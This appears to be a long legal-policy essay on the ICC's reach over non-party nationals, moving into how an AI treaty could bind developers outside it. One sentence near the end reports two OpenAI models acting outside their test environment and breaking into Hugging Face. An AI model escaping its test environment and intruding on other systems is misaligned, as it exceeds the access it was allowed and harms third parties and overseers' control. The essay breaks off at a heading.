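Callixte Mbarushimana was a leader of the FDLR, a mainly Rwandan Hutu armed group in eastern Congo, and lived in France as a refugee. Rwanda has never joined the Court, but Congo is a member, and its government referred the situation in the country to the Court in 2004, according to UN News' *Rwandan rebel leader wanted by ICC for alleged war crimes* (2010). The judges issued a sealed warrant for his arrest on 28 September 2010. French police arrested him on 11 October, according to the ICC's *Callixte Mbarushimana arrested in France for crimes against humanity and war crimes* (2010).

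France sent Callixte Mbarushimana to The Hague in January 2011, so territorial jurisdiction has put a non-party national in custody. He did not go to trial, because in December 2011 a majority of the pre-trial judges refused to confirm the charges. They did so partly because they did not think he had contributed significantly to the group's crimes. *Callixte Mbarushimana released from custody on French territory* (2011) reports that he flew back to Paris, where police took him straight to a magistrate. France was already investigating him over the 1994 Rwandan genocide.

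The case against Ntaganda got much further. He had commanded fighters in north-eastern Congo in 2002 and 2003, and later helped lead M23, another Congolese rebel group. He surrendered in 2013 after losing a struggle inside M23, and the Court convicted him on all 18 counts, including murder, rape and the use of child soldiers.

His nationality makes him an imperfect test of the Court's reach. He came from Rwanda but grew up in Congo and served as a general in its army. If he was Congolese, the Court could have tried him on the basis of nationality alone.

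Neither man resembles the defendant Washington worried about in 1998. Mbarushimana's group was an enemy of the Rwandan government, which had no reason to protect him, and Ntaganda gave himself up. The Court has not yet used its territorial jurisdiction to try a soldier or official for carrying out the policy of a non-party state that objected.

### Afghanistan: permission to investigate, but no American suspect

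Afghanistan joined the Court in 2003, which brought American forces there within its territorial jurisdiction. In 2016 the Prosecutor's office said it had grounds to believe that American soldiers had tortured or otherwise mistreated at least 61 detainees and that CIA officers had done the same to at least 27, mostly in 2003 and 2004. The CIA had allegedly held some of them in secret prisons in Poland, Romania and Lithuania, also members of the Court.

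Fatou Bensouda asked for permission to investigate in November 2017. Her request also covered the Taliban and Afghan government forces. The pre-trial judges refused on 12 April 2019, a week after the United States revoked her visa. They accepted that there was a reasonable basis to believe that crimes had occurred. But they thought an investigation would not serve the interests of justice, because too much time had passed and the governments concerned were unlikely to cooperate.

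This reasoning would have rewarded governments for refusing to cooperate. The appeals judges authorised the investigation on 5 March 2020, holding that the pre-trial judges should not have assessed the interests of justice themselves.

The work stopped within weeks because the Afghan government asked the Prosecutor to defer to its own inquiries. The Taliban then took power in August 2021. On 27 September Karim Khan, who had succeeded Bensouda, asked to resume the investigation, but he said he would concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State's Afghan branch and give the other alleged crimes, including those by Americans, lower priority. The ICC's *Warrant of arrest for Neda Mohammad Nadim* (2026) records that in October 2022 the judges allowed him to resume.

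Khan said that his resources were limited and that the Taliban's crimes were large in scale and continuing. These were reasonable grounds, since the alleged American crimes were nearly twenty years old and the evidence would have been hard to get. But Afghan victims had no other international prosecutor to turn to, and his decision effectively ended the American part of the investigation.

The Court's investigation of the Taliban led to four arrest warrants in 2025, all for persecution on gender and political grounds. The judges unsealed them on 5 October 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Splitting the ICC’s Afghanistan Investigation* (2026). By then the judges had ordered prosecutors to investigate the Taliban's crimes since 2021 separately.

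On 12 November 2026, ICC judges closed the original Afghanistan investigation (*Decision closing the situation in the Islamic Republic of Afghanistan*, 2026), which also ended the inquiry into Islamic State. According to Reuters' *Judges close part of ICC Afghanistan investigations* (2026), the judges did so because prosecutors had not shown they could investigate these allegations effectively. Prosecutors have appealed.

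The closure has a weak legal basis. Priya Urs and Miles Jackson point out in *Pre-Trial Chamber II of the ICC Closes (or Attempts to Close?)* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the Court's regulations let judges close an investigation's record after the Prosecutor reports that no further work is likely. Prosecutors had made no such report. Afghan civil society groups made the same objection in *The ICC Must Reverse the Closure of the Original Afghanistan Situation* (Rawadari, 2026). They added that the judges acted while an appeal against the split was pending and apparently without asking victims for their views.

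There is no public evidence that the judges were trying to appease Washington, though the timing invites suspicion because Washington had designated the whole Court a month earlier. The judges had ordered the split in July, before that designation. Two of the three, Rosario Aitala and Sergio Ugalde, had also approved the warrant for Putin, which was not a cautious decision.

The closure does not protect Americans permanently, because the same regulation allows the Prosecutor to reopen an investigation and Article 12 has not changed. But more than six years after the appeals judges gave permission, the Court has no public case against any American.

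### Russia: six warrants and a visit to Mongolia

The Court issued a warrant for a Russian official before it issued one for Putin. In June 2022 the judges ordered the arrest of three men over the 2008 war in Georgia. One of them, Mikhail Mindzaev, was a lieutenant general in Russia's interior ministry who had served as interior minister of the breakaway region of South Ossetia.

In the Ukraine investigation, the judges issued warrants on 17 March 2023 for Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, and his commissioner for children's rights, Maria Lvova-Belova, over the deportation of children from occupied parts of Ukraine. In 2024 they issued four more over attacks on Ukraine's electricity system. These were for the former defence minister Sergei Shoigu, the head of the armed forces, Valery Gerasimov, and two other senior commanders.

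Putin began to avoid some member states. South Africa was due to host the August 2023 summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Its president, Cyril Ramaphosa, told a court that arresting Putin would amount to a declaration of war on Russia. Putin attended by video link instead. He also stayed away from the 2025 BRICS summit in Brazil, and his aide Yuri Ushakov openly gave the warrant as a reason.

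In September 2024, Mongolia became the first member of the Court to receive Vladimir Putin since the Court issued a warrant for his arrest. It gave him a ceremonial welcome and did not try to arrest him. A government spokesperson explained that Mongolia bought about 95 percent of its petroleum products and more than a fifth of its electricity from its neighbours. Its only neighbours are Russia and China, so an arrest could have put much of its energy supply at risk.

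Mongolia also argued that Putin was immune as a head of state. The judges rejected this in October 2024, found that Mongolia had broken its obligations, and referred the matter to the Assembly of States Parties. The Assembly can criticise a member, but the treaty sets no penalty for failing to make an arrest. Putin visited another member, Tajikistan, in October 2025, and again left freely.

Russia has retaliated against the people responsible for the warrants. Three days after the judges announced the warrant for Putin, Russian investigators opened a criminal case against Khan and the three judges who approved it. Russia put Khan and several judges on its wanted list and made it a crime to help the Court act against Russians. In December 2025 a Moscow court convicted Khan and eight judges in their absence and sentenced them to up to 15 years in prison.

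These convictions work much like the Court's own warrants, in that the judges are safe as long as they avoid Russia and countries that might hand them over. American sanctions have disrupted their lives more, because European banks and hotels use American payment systems but do not enforce Russian judgments. Russia has also tried to spy on the Court. In 2022 Dutch intelligence caught a Russian military intelligence officer posing as a Brazilian to start an internship there.

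### Israel: a live jurisdiction dispute and divided members

Palestine accepted the Court's authority by declaration in January 2015 and joined the treaty at about the same time. Bensouda opened an investigation in March 2021. On 21 November 2024 the judges issued warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant, defence minister until earlier that month. The main allegation is that they used starvation as a method of warfare in Gaza. The judges also issued a warrant for Mohammed Deif, a Hamas commander, and ended his case in 2025 after confirming his death.

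Israel denies that the Court has authority over its citizens. Besides citing the Oslo Accords, it argues that Palestine is not a sovereign state. Lawyers still disagree about whether it is one. Denys Keshkentii and Nir Plesser, in a paper described in Legal Theory Blog's *Keshkentii & Plesser on the Palestine Situation at the ICC* (2026), distinguish Palestine as a place name from the Palestinian people as holders of a right to self-determination. A people can have that right before it has a state that can join treaties.

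On the day they issued the warrants, the pre-trial judges dismissed Israel's challenge as premature. In April 2025 the appeals judges overturned that dismissal and told the pre-trial judges to consider the challenge properly, but did not say that Israel was right. In July 2025 the pre-trial judges refused to withdraw the warrants while they considered the challenge.

Netanyahu has also attacked Khan's motives. His office called the warrant "bogus" and linked it to allegations of sexual misconduct against Khan (Eichner, 2026, *Netanyahu tells Mamdani to ‘focus on New York’ amid arrest threat*). Netanyahu accused Khan of using the warrant to protect himself (Moore, 2026, *Netanyahu says his arrest warrant is a 'political shield'*). Khan has denied the misconduct. Even if Netanyahu is right about Khan's motives, three judges examined the evidence and issued the warrants unanimously.

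The members have disagreed about what they would do if Netanyahu visited:

- Ireland, the Netherlands, Slovenia and Canada said soon after the warrants that they would comply with them.
- France said that Netanyahu had immunity because Israel is not a member, although it had supported the warrant for Putin.
- Friedrich Merz, who was about to become Germany's chancellor, said in February 2025 that he would find a way for Netanyahu to visit without being arrested.
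- Poland promised safe passage to Israeli leaders for a ceremony at Auschwitz in January 2025, though Netanyahu did not attend.
- Hungary welcomed him in April 2025, and the judges later found that it had broken its obligations.

France's argument does not help Gallant much, because he had left office before the judges issued the warrant.

In July 2026 New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, threatened Netanyahu with arrest. The threat had little legal force, because the American Servicemembers' Protection Act also bars state and local authorities from cooperating with the Court.

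### What a warrant does without an arrest

The warrants have had a limited effect on travel. Putin can still visit China, India, the Gulf and the United States, none of which has a duty to the Court to arrest him. Most European governments would not have invited him after 2022 anyway, so the warrant has mainly kept him from visiting friendlier members such as South Africa and Brazil. Netanyahu has probably lost more, because many of the countries he now has to avoid were Israel's close partners.

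Even flying over a member state carries some risk of arrest. In April 2025, Netanyahu took a longer route from Hungary to Washington. The Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* reported that this was to avoid countries that might enforce the warrant if his plane had to land. In July 2026, however, he flew to Washington over several members, according to Justice in Conflict's *Obligations, up in the Air?* (2026), which examines whether they had a duty to arrest him. There is a legal argument that they did, because a state's territory includes its airspace. But forcing down a prime minister's plane would be dangerous, and none of them tried.

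Much of the diplomatic strain falls on the Court's members. South Africa spent months looking for a way to avoid its obligation to arrest Putin. Mongolia had to choose between the Court and Russia, a neighbour that supplies its fuel. A warrant therefore gives members a reason to keep a suspect away, but it also lets the suspect test their loyalty by proposing a visit.

The Court's warrants have not isolated the wanted leaders. On 19 November 2026 Putin, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. It warned the Court against "abusing its jurisdiction", according to Meduza's *Putin, Trump, and Xi warn International Criminal Court against ‘abusing its jurisdiction’* (2026). AFP's *China, US, Russia issue 'Declaration toward Peace' after first summit* (2026) lists keeping the Court in check among their common aims, along with an overhaul of the UN. The Kremlin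 published the full text, according to The Insider's *Leaders of Russia, China, and U.S. adopt “peace declaration”* (2026).

Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, complained that nearly every commitment in the declaration either protected its signatories from being held to account or repeated an old promise. The declaration also shows that the three governments find the Court troublesome enough to mention. This is a change for Washington, which under Joe Biden had supported the investigation of Russians in Ukraine.

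A warrant does not expire, so a suspect who is safe today can suddenly face arrest when politics changes. Duterte seemed safe while his ally Ferdinand Marcos Jr. was refusing to work with the Court. The two families then fell out, and in March 2025 Marcos's police arrested Duterte and put him on a plane to The Hague. But a change of government does not always bring a suspect to the Court. Sudan's army removed al-Bashir in 2019, and its leaders have still not handed him over.

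### Do unenforced warrants weaken the Court?

Critics argue that a court loses authority each time a wanted man visits a member state and flies home. Al-Bashir did this for years, travelling to Chad, Kenya, Malawi, Djibouti, Uganda, South Africa and Jordan, among other members, and none suffered a serious penalty. The appeals judges ruled against Jordan but overturned the decision to report it to the Assembly and the Security Council. Mongolia and Hungary could reasonably expect similar treatment.

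The critics also have a point about fairness to both sides. Without an arrest there is no trial, so the victims never get a verdict and the suspect can keep claiming that the prosecutors have no evidence. *When Will the OTP Seek to Confirm the Charges* (Opinio Juris, 2026) proposes a partial remedy, which is to test the evidence against Netanyahu and Gallant at a public hearing in their absence. The treaty allows a hearing on the charges without the suspect if he has fled or cannot be found, and judges held one in 2025 for the Ugandan rebel leader Joseph Kony. By August 2026, 21 months after the warrants, the deputy prosecutors had shown no sign of requesting one for Netanyahu and Gallant.

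Prosecutors could also keep more warrants secret. French police arrested Mbarushimana 13 days after the judges issued his sealed warrant. Secrecy is much less useful against a president, because the countries he visits decide on political grounds whether to arrest him. South Africa would probably have been no more willing to detain Putin if his warrant had been secret.

Most of the damage to the Court comes from members that ignore their obligations. If judges issued warrants only when an arrest was likely, a leader powerful enough to frighten the Court's members could avoid a warrant. That would give Russia and Israel much of the exemption that the Rome conference refused the United States.

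Restraint has not protected the Court much either. Justice in Conflict's *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court’s jurisdiction* (2026) warned that the Court risked being "hollowed out" because members seemed ready to change the treaty to satisfy Trump. By then the inquiry into alleged American crimes in Afghanistan had been dormant for five years, but Washington still cited it as a reason for the sanctions.

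## Did the Court change behaviour without the superpowers?

The Court had secured nine convictions in 23 years by the end of 2025, and it costs its members about €200 million a year. *Assessing the International Criminal Court* (2018) lists the expense and the small number of convictions among the common complaints about it. The Yugoslav tribunal convicted about 90 people in 24 years. None of the 161 people it indicted for war crimes was still at large when it closed, largely because the United States and the European Union made aid and membership talks depend on handing suspects over.

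A criminal court can matter without holding many trials, if people commit fewer crimes because it exists. Researchers have looked for this effect mainly in countries with a history of civil war.

### Why would a violent government join?

Simmons and Danner (2010), in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court*, studied which of 189 countries ratified the Rome Statute between 1998 and 2007, and how quickly. They expected peaceful democracies to join, which could do so at little risk. They also expected governments with weak courts and a recent civil war to join. Opponents of such a government had no reason to believe its promises to stop attacking civilians. Joining the Court could make those promises more believable, because the government's own leaders could then be prosecuted if it broke them. Political scientists call this a credible commitment.

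The ratifications fit this pattern. Simmons and Danner compared each group with undemocratic countries with no civil war in the 1990s. In any given quarter, peaceful democracies were about twelve times as likely to ratify, and undemocratic countries with a recent civil war nearly three times as likely. Democracies with a recent civil war were just over 60 percent less likely. They suggested India, Indonesia and Bangladesh as examples of countries that would not join, but Bangladesh ratified in the spring the study appeared. Countries with large armed forces were also less likely to ratify.

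A more cynical explanation is that governments joined so that the Court would prosecute their rebels. Simmons and Danner replied that the Prosecutor investigates a whole conflict, including the government's side, and that countries with an ongoing war were no quicker to join. The Court's later record gives the cynical explanation more support. The governments of Uganda and Mali asked the Court to investigate, and everyone it has publicly charged there belonged to a group fighting the government.

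Simmons and Danner also found that, among the least democratic countries with civil wars, those that had ratified the treaty were almost eight times as likely to reach a year without fighting. But this estimate came from only 16 pauses in 28 countries, and it was not statistically significant when they sorted countries by the rule of law instead of democracy. Ratification also made peace agreements more likely in countries with weak institutions, while signing without ratifying did not.

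### Members choose to join

It is hard to tell whether the Court caused any of this, because states choose whether to join. A president who wants to end a civil war may ratify the treaty and negotiate with the rebels for that reason, and the war might have paused without the Court. The theory of credible commitments makes this explanation harder to rule out, because it implies that governments join when they already want less violence.

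Simmons and Danner tried to solve the problem by using factors that affect whether a country joins the Court but should not affect whether it makes peace. One was whether the country had to amend its constitution first, as Chile did. If countries without that obstacle joined more often and also made peace more often, joining itself was probably helping. Another factor was the number of human rights treaties a country had ratified. This one weakens their result on peace agreements, because a reforming government might well both ratify those treaties and make peace with rebels.

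Kelley's study of the Article 98 agreements avoids part of this difficulty, but she tested only whether governments kept a promise to the Court, not whether their soldiers killed fewer people.

### Killings of civilians

The best-known study of deterrence is Jo and Simmons's *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (2016). It covers 101 countries that had been through a civil war since 1945, and 264 rebel groups, from 1989 to 2011. It uses media reports to count the civilians whom government forces or rebels deliberately killed each year.

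They expected the Court to deter people in two ways. Some would fear a trial, in The Hague or at home, and others would fear losing aid, allies or public support if the Court accused them. The table gives their main estimates.

| Change | Deliberate killings by government forces | Deliberate killings by rebels |
|---|---|---|
| The country ratifies | About 47 percent fewer | No reduction |
| The Prosecutor takes one more step a year (an examination, investigation or warrant), averaged over three years | About 43 percent fewer | About 17 percent fewer |
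| National law on these crimes improves by one step on a four-point scale | About 39 percent fewer | No reduction |

The results for rebels were weaker than they first appeared. Jo and Simmons (2017) corrected them after Michael Broache, a political scientist, found duplicate entries in the data. The Prosecutor's actions still seemed to deter rebels, but the effect was only marginally statistically significant. Ratification now appeared to be associated with more killing by rebels, the opposite of what the theory predicted. The error did not affect the results for governments.

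Jo and Simmons tried to correct for self-selection by controlling for civil war, democracy, the rule of law and each country's earlier use of trials and amnesties, and by comparing members with otherwise similar non-members. They acknowledged that such comparisons cannot account for unmeasured differences.

OpenGlobalRights, a human rights website, published a critique of an earlier version of the study, pointing out that killings had often fallen before a country ratified. That version put the average reduction at 60 percent, according to openDemocracy, which carried the same essay. The published estimate is smaller, but the objection about timing still applies. If violence was already falling when a government joined, ratification may have followed the decline instead of causing it.

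The data have other weaknesses. Government forces deliberately killed civilians on a recorded scale in only about a tenth of the country-years, so a few very violent governments could greatly affect the averages. The count of the Prosecutor's actions is a single worldwide figure for each year, so its effect is very hard to separate from a general trend, even with the study's controls for time.

They also found that governments that had ratified killed fewer civilians the more aid they received, whereas aid made little difference to those that had not. This would help to explain how a court without police could influence governments, since donors can punish them in ways that judges can't. But the aid data ended in 2004, so they had to estimate the later figures statistically, and those years made up most of the Court's working life up to 2011.

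Later research on African civil wars found almost the reverse. The Court had failed to deter government forces there, but rebels seemed to kill fewer civilians when the Court took more action during a war. Most of that action was against rebels, so they had more reason to worry. The research found no sign that the Court had led either side to kill more people. According to Dancy (2024), scholars are still divided between those who think international criminal law deters some atrocities, those who doubt it deters any, and those who think it may cause more.

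The Court has probably restrained some people, but the 47 percent estimate is too uncertain to use as a measure of lives saved. Individual cases are better evidence of who can be deterred. Vicente Castaño, a Colombian paramilitary leader, reportedly demobilised partly because he feared the Court, and Colombia's two main rebel groups wrote internal assessments of their risk of prosecution. These cases all involved organised groups with something to gain from a settlement. Jo and Simmons found little effect in Sudan or Libya, where the Court had issued warrants.

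### New crimes in national law

The Court's influence on national law is easier to see because a statute has a date and a text. Jo and Simmons found that ratification predicted reforms to national laws on international crimes better than democracy or the rule of law did. Complementarity gives governments a practical reason to make these reforms, which help them keep cases in their own courts.

Uganda passed a law in 2010 that lets its High Court try the Statute's crimes. Guinea, Colombia and Georgia made reforms after the Prosecutor began examining events there. In 2021 the Prosecutor closed the Colombian examination because the country's own courts were handling the cases. Even Sudan, which never joined, changed its law after the Court began investigating Darfur, but its prosecutions there were half-hearted.

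Jo and Simmons also cite work by Geoff Dancy and Florencia Montal on 46 African states between 1999 and 2011. Dancy and Montal found that the Court's investigations led to more human rights prosecutions and guilty verdicts in national courts. These are better evidence of changed behaviour than a new statute, which a government can pass and ignore.

A national law is not always a substitute for the Court. Simmons and Danner found that in countries with weak institutions, outlawing crimes against humanity domestically did not make peace agreements more likely, and may have made them less likely. A government's opponents have little reason to trust a law that the government's own courts will enforce.

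Some of these laws also allow trials of people the Court can't prosecute. Germany wrote the Statute's crimes into its own code in 2002 and allowed its courts to try them wherever they happen. In January 2022 a court in Koblenz used that code to sentence Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian intelligence officer, to life in prison for crimes against humanity. Syria has never joined the Court, and Russia and China vetoed a Security Council referral in 2014, so the Court almost certainly couldn't have tried him.

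### Bower's case for going ahead without the powerful

The political scientist Adam Bower thinks a treaty can change what governments regard as acceptable even if the strongest ones reject it. His book *Norms without the Great Powers* (2017) compares the Court with the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines, which the United States, Russia and China also stayed out of. *Norm development without the great powers*, the 2012 dissertation behind the book, defends the strategy of both treaties' supporters, who preferred strict rules with incomplete membership to weaker rules that the great powers would accept from the start.

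According to E-International Relations' *Review* of the book, Bower found that the landmine treaty had a clearer effect on outsiders than the Court did. Several states that had not joined that treaty came to support an eventual complete ban. With the Court, he found "meaningful adaptation" but not full acceptance of its norms. Outside powers affected how the Court worked, and dealing with it also limited their own freedom of action. Steinberg's *Politics and Justice at the International Criminal Court* likewise describes a court that has adapted to outside political pressure and to oversight by its members.

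Bower attributed the difference partly to what the two treaties require. A state can comply with the landmine ban by giving up a weapon. The Court challenges a government's control over criminal justice and needs other states to make arrests and provide evidence, so a powerful opponent has more ways to obstruct it.

The Security Council's votes are good evidence for his argument. In February 2011 all fifteen members, including the United States, Russia and China, voted to refer Libya to the Court. Six years earlier the United States and China had only abstained when the Council referred Darfur. But the Libyan resolution also exempted personnel from other non-party states, so the three powers accepted the Court's standards for Muammar Gaddafi's government but not for themselves. There is much less evidence that any of them changed how its own forces behave because of the Court.

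Bower concluded that going ahead without the great powers had not, on balance, harmed efforts to punish atrocities. That still seems right for the choice made in 1998, because the United States probably would not have ratified a weaker treaty either. His broader optimism is harder to defend now. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, and the United States has sanctioned people at the Court since his book came out.

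An earlier paper by Bower suggests that complaints about particular rules should be less dangerous to the Court than attacks on its basic norms. By that standard, Washington's challenge is fairly mild, since it wants non-members exempted without denying that war criminals deserve punishment. But US sanctions may lead a bank to stop serving the Court whatever reason Washington gives for them, so a government that shares the Court's norms can still do it great damage.

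### Goldsmith's prediction

The American law professor Jack Goldsmith, who served in the Bush administration, argued the opposite in *The Self-Defeating International Criminal Court* (2003). He thought the Court needed American political, military and economic support to succeed, but that its claim that it could try Americans guaranteed American opposition. He concluded that it would fail to punish the worst offenders and might do harm by discouraging the United States from protecting human rights abroad. That year he and the political scientist Stephen Krasner also wrote an article, which Jo and Simmons quote, calling the idea that the Court would save lives "wishful thinking" and warning that its prosecutions could aggravate conflicts.

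He was largely right about powerful suspects. The Court has not tried anyone whom a strong government was determined to protect, and the Yugoslav tribunal's record shows how much American and European pressure can help. But more American support for the Court would not have put Netanyahu in custody, since the United States is his main protector.

The prediction about deterrence was too confident, because the evidence points to at least some effect on some governments or rebels. The Court's warrants did real harm in some conflicts, but the wider studies have not found that the Court generally prolongs wars. Sudan expelled 13 foreign aid organisations immediately after the judges issued the first warrant for al-Bashir in March 2009. In Uganda, the rebel leader Joseph Kony demanded an end to the warrants and never signed the 2008 peace agreement, although his group had entered the talks after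 the judges issued the warrants.

The Court could have been too weak to deter anyone and still have kept wars going with its threats, though Jo and Simmons thought it odd to argue both. A commander planning a massacre may not take a distant court seriously, but a leader who already has a warrant against him has good reason not to give up power.

The American restraint that Goldsmith feared has mostly not occurred, despite the disputes over peacekeepers from 2002 to 2004. In 2011 the United States bombed Gaddafi's forces weeks after helping to refer Libya to the Court, and it sent about 100 military advisers to central Africa to help hunt for Kony, whom the Court wanted. The advisers worked mainly in member states, though the United States had obtained an Article 98 agreement from Uganda.

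He also expected more consistent American opposition than the Court faced. The 2002 Act had always allowed the United States to help bring foreigners to justice for atrocities, and Barack Obama's government used that freedom. It sent observers to the Assembly of States Parties, and from 2013 it could pay up to $5 million for information leading to the arrest of fugitives wanted by the Court. Besides transferring Ntaganda, it took custody of Dominic Ongwen, one of Kony's commanders, in the Central African Republic in January 2015. The Court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

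In December 2022 Congress relaxed the restrictions on helping the Court with cases about Ukraine, and in July 2023 Joe Biden ordered his officials to share evidence of Russian crimes. This help made a practical difference, especially with arrests, but the United States gave it only against people it already opposed.

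## On what legal basis could an AI agreement bind developers in non-party states?

The Court can try a soldier from a non-party state if he commits a crime on a member's territory. But a developer in a non-party state can train its model at home, where training is legal, and might not do anything on the territory of an AI agreement's members until it starts selling the finished model to their citizens. Most proposals for such an agreement avoid this problem by putting pressure on outsiders instead of claiming authority over them.

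### What the proposals would do to outsiders

Oscar Pearce, an Australian legal researcher, draws the closest comparison with the Court. In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, he points out that limits on AI development would fall mainly on companies and researchers, whereas arms-control bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) deal with states. He therefore suggests borrowing two features of the Rome Statute. Under complementarity, national regulators would deal with developers first. The cooperation duties in Part 9 would help when a company, its engineers and its data centres are in different countries. He wants to close what he calls the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole", in which a company does forbidden work in a permissive country and then profits from it elsewhere.

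Pearce acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because the Court tries human beings, and for crimes that many people would find far more heinous than exceeding a limit on computing power. He thinks governments are unlikely to put AI development under an international criminal court, and prefers penalties like those in the European Union's AI Act. He assumes that governments have overcome the political obstacles to a treaty, so he does not explain how it would bind a developer whose government had refused to join.

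Complementarity doesn't help much if a developer's home state has no limit on training, because the state's regulator then has nothing to enforce. By contrast, killing prisoners is a crime in a soldier's own country, so his government can prosecute him and keep the case out of the ICC.

A 2025 proposal for an agreement among middle powers assumes that neither superpower will join at first. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. The Rome Statute took effect after sixty states of any size had ratified it, but counting states would be a poor test here because the members' influence would depend on their markets. The population threshold is harder to meet than the economic one. The European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have well over a fifth of the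 world's output but less than a tenth of its people, so they would need India or several other large developing countries to join.

The members would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. If a non-member pursued dangerous research towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), the members would impose penalties that rose in agreed steps from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. They would take each step together so that no single member suffered all the retaliation. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

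The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, starts from the opposite assumption. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead, each with a veto. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a level that 50 to 100 models had passed by mid-2025.

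Article IV of the MIRI draft requires each member to obey this limit and impose it on "any entity within its jurisdiction". The limit therefore creates no duty for a company in a non-party state. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft confirms that members need not enforce the limit on outsiders, but must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against development in non-party states.

The draft has several such measures. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-party states. Outsiders could still rent computing power in member states, where inspectors would monitor its use. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could cut off this access too. Article VIII forbids members to fund, host, teach or otherwise assist prohibited research. In a separate explanation, MIRI writes that this ban should also apply to members' citizens and companies abroad.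 It also recommends banning imports of AI services developed in non-party states.

| Measure | Who would have to obey it | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips to outsiders | Members' companies | Members' control over their own exports |
| Blocking outside AI services | Anyone selling or importing them in a member state | Territory |
| Forbidding help to outside projects | Members' citizens and companies, including those abroad | Nationality |
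| Sanctions and embargoes | Members' banks and businesses | Members' control over their own trade |
| Sabotage or military strikes | Nobody | A disputed claim of self-defence |

The first four measures could greatly harm an outside developer, but they don't make its training unlawful. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also relies on pressure. He imagines an agreement between China and NATO members, and expects them to press other states to sign.

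The legal case for using force against a non-party is weak. Article XII of the MIRI draft allows cyber or military operations, as a last resort, against a party or a non-party that develops superintelligence "in violation of" the treaty's limits. But a state can't violate a treaty it has not joined. The draft also cites Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments extend this right to an attack that is about to happen, but a training run that might produce a dangerous system is much further from an attack. Under the draft, members also promise not to treat one another's strikes as aggression, but that promise would not bind a non-party that was attacked.

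The draft's better legal ideas depend on consent. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but might not be able to join the treaty, so Scher and colleagues suggest it could declare itself bound. Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections in this way without belonging to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ukraine similarly accepted the Court's authority before joining. The draft also requires a departing member to spend its 12-month notice period helping to neutralise its large chip clusters. This duty is easier to defend than one imposed on an outsider, because the departing state agreed to it when it joined.

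### One developer, three countries

Suppose a company based in X, a non-party state, trains a model there using more than 10^24 operations. It sells access to users in Y and rents servers in Z to run the model for them. Y and Z belong to an agreement that forbids training on this scale.

A state needs a recognised link to someone before it can make rules for them. *Realspace Sovereigns in Cyberspace*, an article about who may regulate internet domain names, lists territory and nationality as the most widely accepted links. It treats effects inside the state's territory as an addition to the territorial rule when someone acts abroad. Enforcing a rule is a separate matter. The judges in the *Lotus* case said that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission, so even a state that can make a rule for a company abroad cannot send inspectors there unless the other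 state agrees.

Z has the simplest legal position because the servers are on its soil. It can require the server owner to identify customers, admit inspectors and report how much computing each customer uses. It can forbid anyone, wherever they are based, to train a model above the limit on those machines, and it can refuse to let the company run the finished model there. It can do little about what the company has already done in X, except ask for details as a condition of renting the servers.

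Y can regulate the sale. It can require the company to test the model before offering it to users in Y, document how it trained the model, report serious incidents and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. If the company refuses, Y can fine it and block the service. A treaty body could do all this for Y and Z if they passed their powers to it, much as states passed theirs to the Court under delegation theory.

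Y could probably go further and refuse any model whose training exceeded the limit. Governments sometimes restrict imports because of how they were produced abroad. In 2001 the World Trade Organization's appeals judges let the United States keep a ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets, after the United States had made its rules more flexible. Y's rule would give the company a reason not to train the model, but the company could still lawfully train it if it gave up its customers in Y.

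The treaty's drafters could also borrow from the Court's Myanmar rulings, which allowed jurisdiction when one element of a crime happened in a member state. They could create an offence of supplying a model trained above the limit. If a company trained such a model in X, a non-party, and supplied it in Y, a party, Y would have a respectable claim to jurisdiction over the whole offence. The claim would fail if the company supplied nothing to Y and used the model only for its own research inside X, even if that research was the most dangerous possible use of it.

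An unreleased model can still cause damage abroad. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting outside their test environment, had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business report on European enforcement. Suppose the company's model did the same to a hospital in Y. Because the damage occurred in Y, Y would have a good case, even without a sale, for demanding compensation, punishing the company for any offence that included the damage, and requiring it to report what happened.

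Effects are a much weaker basis for a ban that applies before any damage happens. Y would have to argue that the risk of a future catastrophe is an effect on its territory. The cartel in the Alcoa judgment meant to affect American imports, but the company in X may not intend to affect Y and may believe its model is safe. If superintelligence threatens everyone, every state could make the same argument about every developer. X could use it to order Y's companies to stop work on terms Y had never accepted. This is close to universal jurisdiction, which the Rome conference declined to give the Court even for genocide.

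Y and Z can't regulate the company on the basis of nationality, because it has X's nationality, but they can regulate their own citizens and companies. Y can forbid its citizens to work on the training run, its banks to finance it and its chip suppliers to equip it. The American sanctions on the Court rely partly on this kind of authority. If many of the company's engineers come from member states, such bans could badly hurt the project. X could respond by offering those engineers citizenship, and Y has no comparable claim over engineers born in X.

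| Legal basis | Duties it supports | Can it ban training in X? |
|---|---|---|
| Servers in Z | Customer checks, inspections and limits on use of the servers | No, only training on Z's servers |
| Sales in Y | Testing, documents, incident reports and withdrawal from the market | No, but Y can refuse the resulting model |
| Effects in Y or Z | Compensation and penalties for actual damage | Only if a risk counts as an effect |
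| Nationality | Bans on members' citizens and companies helping the project | No, but it can deprive the project of staff, money and equipment |

### Why the training ban is the hardest to justify

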